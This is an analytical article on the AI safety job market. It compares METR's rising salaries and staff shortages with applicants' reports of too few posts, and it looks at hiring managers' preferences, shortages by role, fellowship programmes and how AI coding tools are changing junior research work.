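The first two rows come from METR's earlier advert and its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert, which also offered $21,000 for referring a successful candidate. The third comes from METR (2026), which adds that "very experienced and exceptional researchers" could earn much more. The bottom of the pay range rose by 81% in about two years and the top by 38%, although the roles are not identical. Employers usually raise pay like this when they can't find enough of the people they want.

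Thinking Machines Lab is an AI start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Its pay figures come from federal visa filings reported by The American Bazaar, and they exclude signing bonuses and shares. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to give, which its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider is the main difference between its pay and that of the AI companies. When Painter appeared on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), co-host Joe Weisenthal said he would want the money himself and wondered why anyone able to do METR's work would not take $10 million a year from an AI company.

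However, few new graduates can choose between these salaries. METR asks for experienced people, and its advert for a cloud infrastructure engineer requires at least eight years of professional work. A graduate's first offer in AI safety is more likely to be a fellowship. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is equivalent to about $83,000 a year, but it lasts only 12 weeks unless extended. Someone who took it over a permanent job elsewhere would give up security as well as pay. How many people this deters depends on what else they could earn, and neither the adverts nor the interviews cover offers that graduates turned down.

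### What hiring managers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and some were about governance. Teichman chose organisations that MATS knew and summarised impressions without counting answers, so readers can't tell how many people held each view. MATS also depends on donations to run its fellowship, which gives it an interest in finding that fellowships matter.

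The main finding was that technical organisations have too few senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

A bad hire takes up scarce supervision, so employers rely on evidence from people they trust. Teichman found that employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a respected colleague who had, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to references from university professors, because professors tend to call every student brilliant. Relying on trusted colleagues helps people who have already had a mentor in the field. An outstanding graduate without one would have to find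 one first, usually through a fellowship.

Some employers said that three-month fellowships were too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

A few large organisations did have people able to supervise new staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. AI companies also separate safety research from building safety measures into products, and they fill many of the product jobs with engineers they already employ. As a result, even a qualified graduate could find no opening at these organisations.

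### Unfilled posts and rejected applicants

METR is the clearest example of an employer that says it lacks talent. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that a shortage of people limited its growth. It had 35 staff at the time. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage limited how many questions it could study, and that he would be very happy to see ten times as many people in the field. Painter had said on Odd Lots in April that METR was turning down opportunities because it lacked staff.

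The staff figures are consistent with this. McAleese counted 31 FTEs at METR in September 2025, so it added only about four people, or 13%, in 11 months while its advertised pay rose. Immigration rules are less of an obstacle for METR than for many employers, because it can sponsor technical staff for H-1B work visas outside the annual lottery.

Some of METR's hires also come from other safety teams. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), Joe Benton wrote that he was about to join METR. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His move eases METR's shortage but leaves the field the same size, and Anthropic may now need to replace him.

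Applicants say the field has more people than it can use. Two 2026 forum articles on hiring drew on more than 30 interviews. The second added 25 of these, 18 with experienced professionals trying to join AI safety and seven with organisation leaders or recruiters. Thirteen of the professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. A hiring manager elsewhere said that each round brought at least 20 people who looked ready to advance.

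One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort, and five had started their own projects.

Most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article, which was about problems in the hiring system, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. The article also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, so their experiences are a poor guide to what happens to new graduates.

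Employers who report a lack of talent and applicants who report a lack of posts can both be right if senior researchers are scarce and junior ones are plentiful. Suppose 500 people apply for junior posts at an organisation with four senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors. It can take only 12 applicants, however good the others are and however much money it has. It has also been advertising for a fifth senior researcher for months. Filling that post would make room for three more juniors.

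The wider AI job market has the same pattern. Slashdot's *In a Sea of Tech Talent, Companies Can't Find the Workers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes companies struggling to fill specialist AI jobs after large layoffs elsewhere in technology. The number of computer science degrees awarded in the United States more than doubled between 2013 and 2022, but the chief executive of Runway, which makes AI video tools, thought only hundreds of people worldwide could train complex models.

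The professionals in the 2026 interviews had plenty of experience and still failed to get in, so seniority doesn't fully explain who gets hired. Their failure to get research jobs isn't surprising, since 15 years in consulting don't teach someone to choose good alignment experiments. It is harder to explain in operations or communications, where their skills should carry over. Some employers may be judging these candidates badly. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to assess candidates for jobs outside research.

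One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters also complained of applications written by AI, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. A total of 670 applications is therefore weak evidence of how many suitable people an employer turned away. To find out, employers could hire a few candidates from just below their usual standard and compare their work a year later.

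### Shortages by role

The balance between applicants and posts differs a good deal from one kind of work to another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews about three years of published material on hiring, together with some unpublished interviews:

| Kind of work | Who is hard to find | What stops a new graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers | Too few supervisors |
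| AI security | Information security experts | Very few training programmes |
| Policy and governance | People who understand both AI and government | Location, and sometimes citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree |
| Operations and field-building | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff | Few programmes, and jobs that require knowledge of the field |
| Grantmaking | People who can judge many kinds of project | Only 30 to 60 posts worldwide |

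The review found hardly any current public information on hiring at governance organisations, so that row is the least certain. Its evidence on founders and leaders is also mostly anecdotal. It relies heavily on MATS and a few grantmakers, who publish more than other employers, and its findings on technical research partly repeat Teichman's.

Grantmaking is an exception, because a shortage of senior people has opened jobs to junior ones. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has said the job was his first full-time one in AI safety after graduate school. Moving a senior researcher into grantmaking means losing their research, and according to a grantmaker quoted in the review, some of the most important qualities for the job don't depend on experience. But there are so few of these jobs that even doubling them would employ few more graduates.

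New laws could soon add to the demand for experienced people by having independent organisations audit AI companies. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly checks that companies follow their own safety practices, and an assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Veronica Irwin's report on these proposals, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Transformer, November 2026), found that too few people have the skills for this work, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Members of Congress working on a similar bill want the government to do some of the auditing until there are enough auditors.

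Painter told Business Insider that more AI company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. In that case, regulation would increase both the demand for safety staff and the supply of people who want the work, but it would bring in experienced people before graduates.

### Do programmes favour researchers?

Many people in the field think its training programmes prepare too many researchers and too few managers, operations staff and policy specialists. In 2025 one critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and found only three for people who didn't want to do research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, but the two counts use different criteria, and a policy fellowship may consist of research.

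Participant numbers support the criticism. If about 500 people a year finish policy fellowships, they make up roughly a fifth of all fellows, while non-technical staff make up about 45% of the field. At MATS, about 3.9% of applicants who chose policy and strategy for summer 2026 received offers, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research. Some applicants chose both, but these rates don't suggest that policy is easier to enter.

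Operations staff have even fewer programmes. The Astra fellowship has a track for field-builders, who recruit people and run programmes, and the new Generator Residency also trains generalists. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Employers can choose between juniors who share the field's aims and experienced people who don't. University group organisers would be natural candidates, but most study computing or a similar subject and want to become researchers, partly because research pays better.

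Whether this is a mistake depends on how much research knowledge a manager needs. One experienced recruiter persuaded the critic by saying that he could train a researcher to be an adequate manager, but couldn't teach a business graduate enough about the technical work to set priorities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes nearly the opposite view, that research managers don't need to be great researchers. The recruiter's argument is convincing for roles that involve deciding what a technical team works on, but much less so for a role like head of finance.

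The kind of staff an organisation wants also depends on its size. MATS's earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), drew on 31 interviews and divided staff into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing research programme, Connectors create new programmes, and Amplifiers manage and communicate. Organisations with fewer than ten FTEs mainly wanted Iterators, while those with ten to 30 also prioritised Amplifiers. Most technical organisations on McAleese's list are in the smaller group, so a training system built for researchers would have suited them, but it will suit them less as they grow.

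Employers in AI safety policy may not hire the people they say they need. Teichman's interviewees named direct experience of government as a key gap, because people can't learn how agencies and legislatures really work just by reading about them. But a public health professional with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in American government, reported hearing from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid for the field. One person's account can't show how common that attitude is, but if it is common, employers are causing some of the policy shortage themselves.

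### AI systems and junior jobs

AI systems can now do much of the coding and experimental work that junior researchers used to learn on. Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced programs that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

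Ryan Kidd was more encouraging on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, saying that AI coding agents lower the engineering barrier to doing AI research. A mathematician who programs poorly can now run experiments that would once have needed an engineer. The two views are compatible, since coding agents can make research easier to do while making it harder to get hired as a researcher. If everyone can produce working experiments, employers will look for the ability to choose which ones are worth running. Teichman calls this research taste and found it the hardest skill to develop.

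If coding becomes less of a constraint, MATS may give engineering less weight when it scores applicants, which could help strong graduates from outside computing, such as those trained in mathematics or physics. But if research taste comes mainly from years of practice under a good mentor, new graduates will need supervisors, who are already scarce, and will have less routine work to offer them in return.

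So far the evidence is mostly expectations. In late 2025 technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, the people whose work AI is most likely to take over, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, Teichman said that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was moving away from pure execution.

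The two-to-five-year forecast may also be too slow. Joel Becker of METR told Odd Lots in April 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in the year after Teichman's interviews. Yet in June 2026 METR was still hiring mainly for a team that runs evaluations, and it valued software engineering and research execution over research science. It wanted people with these skills who could lead large projects from idea to delivery, which few new graduates have done.
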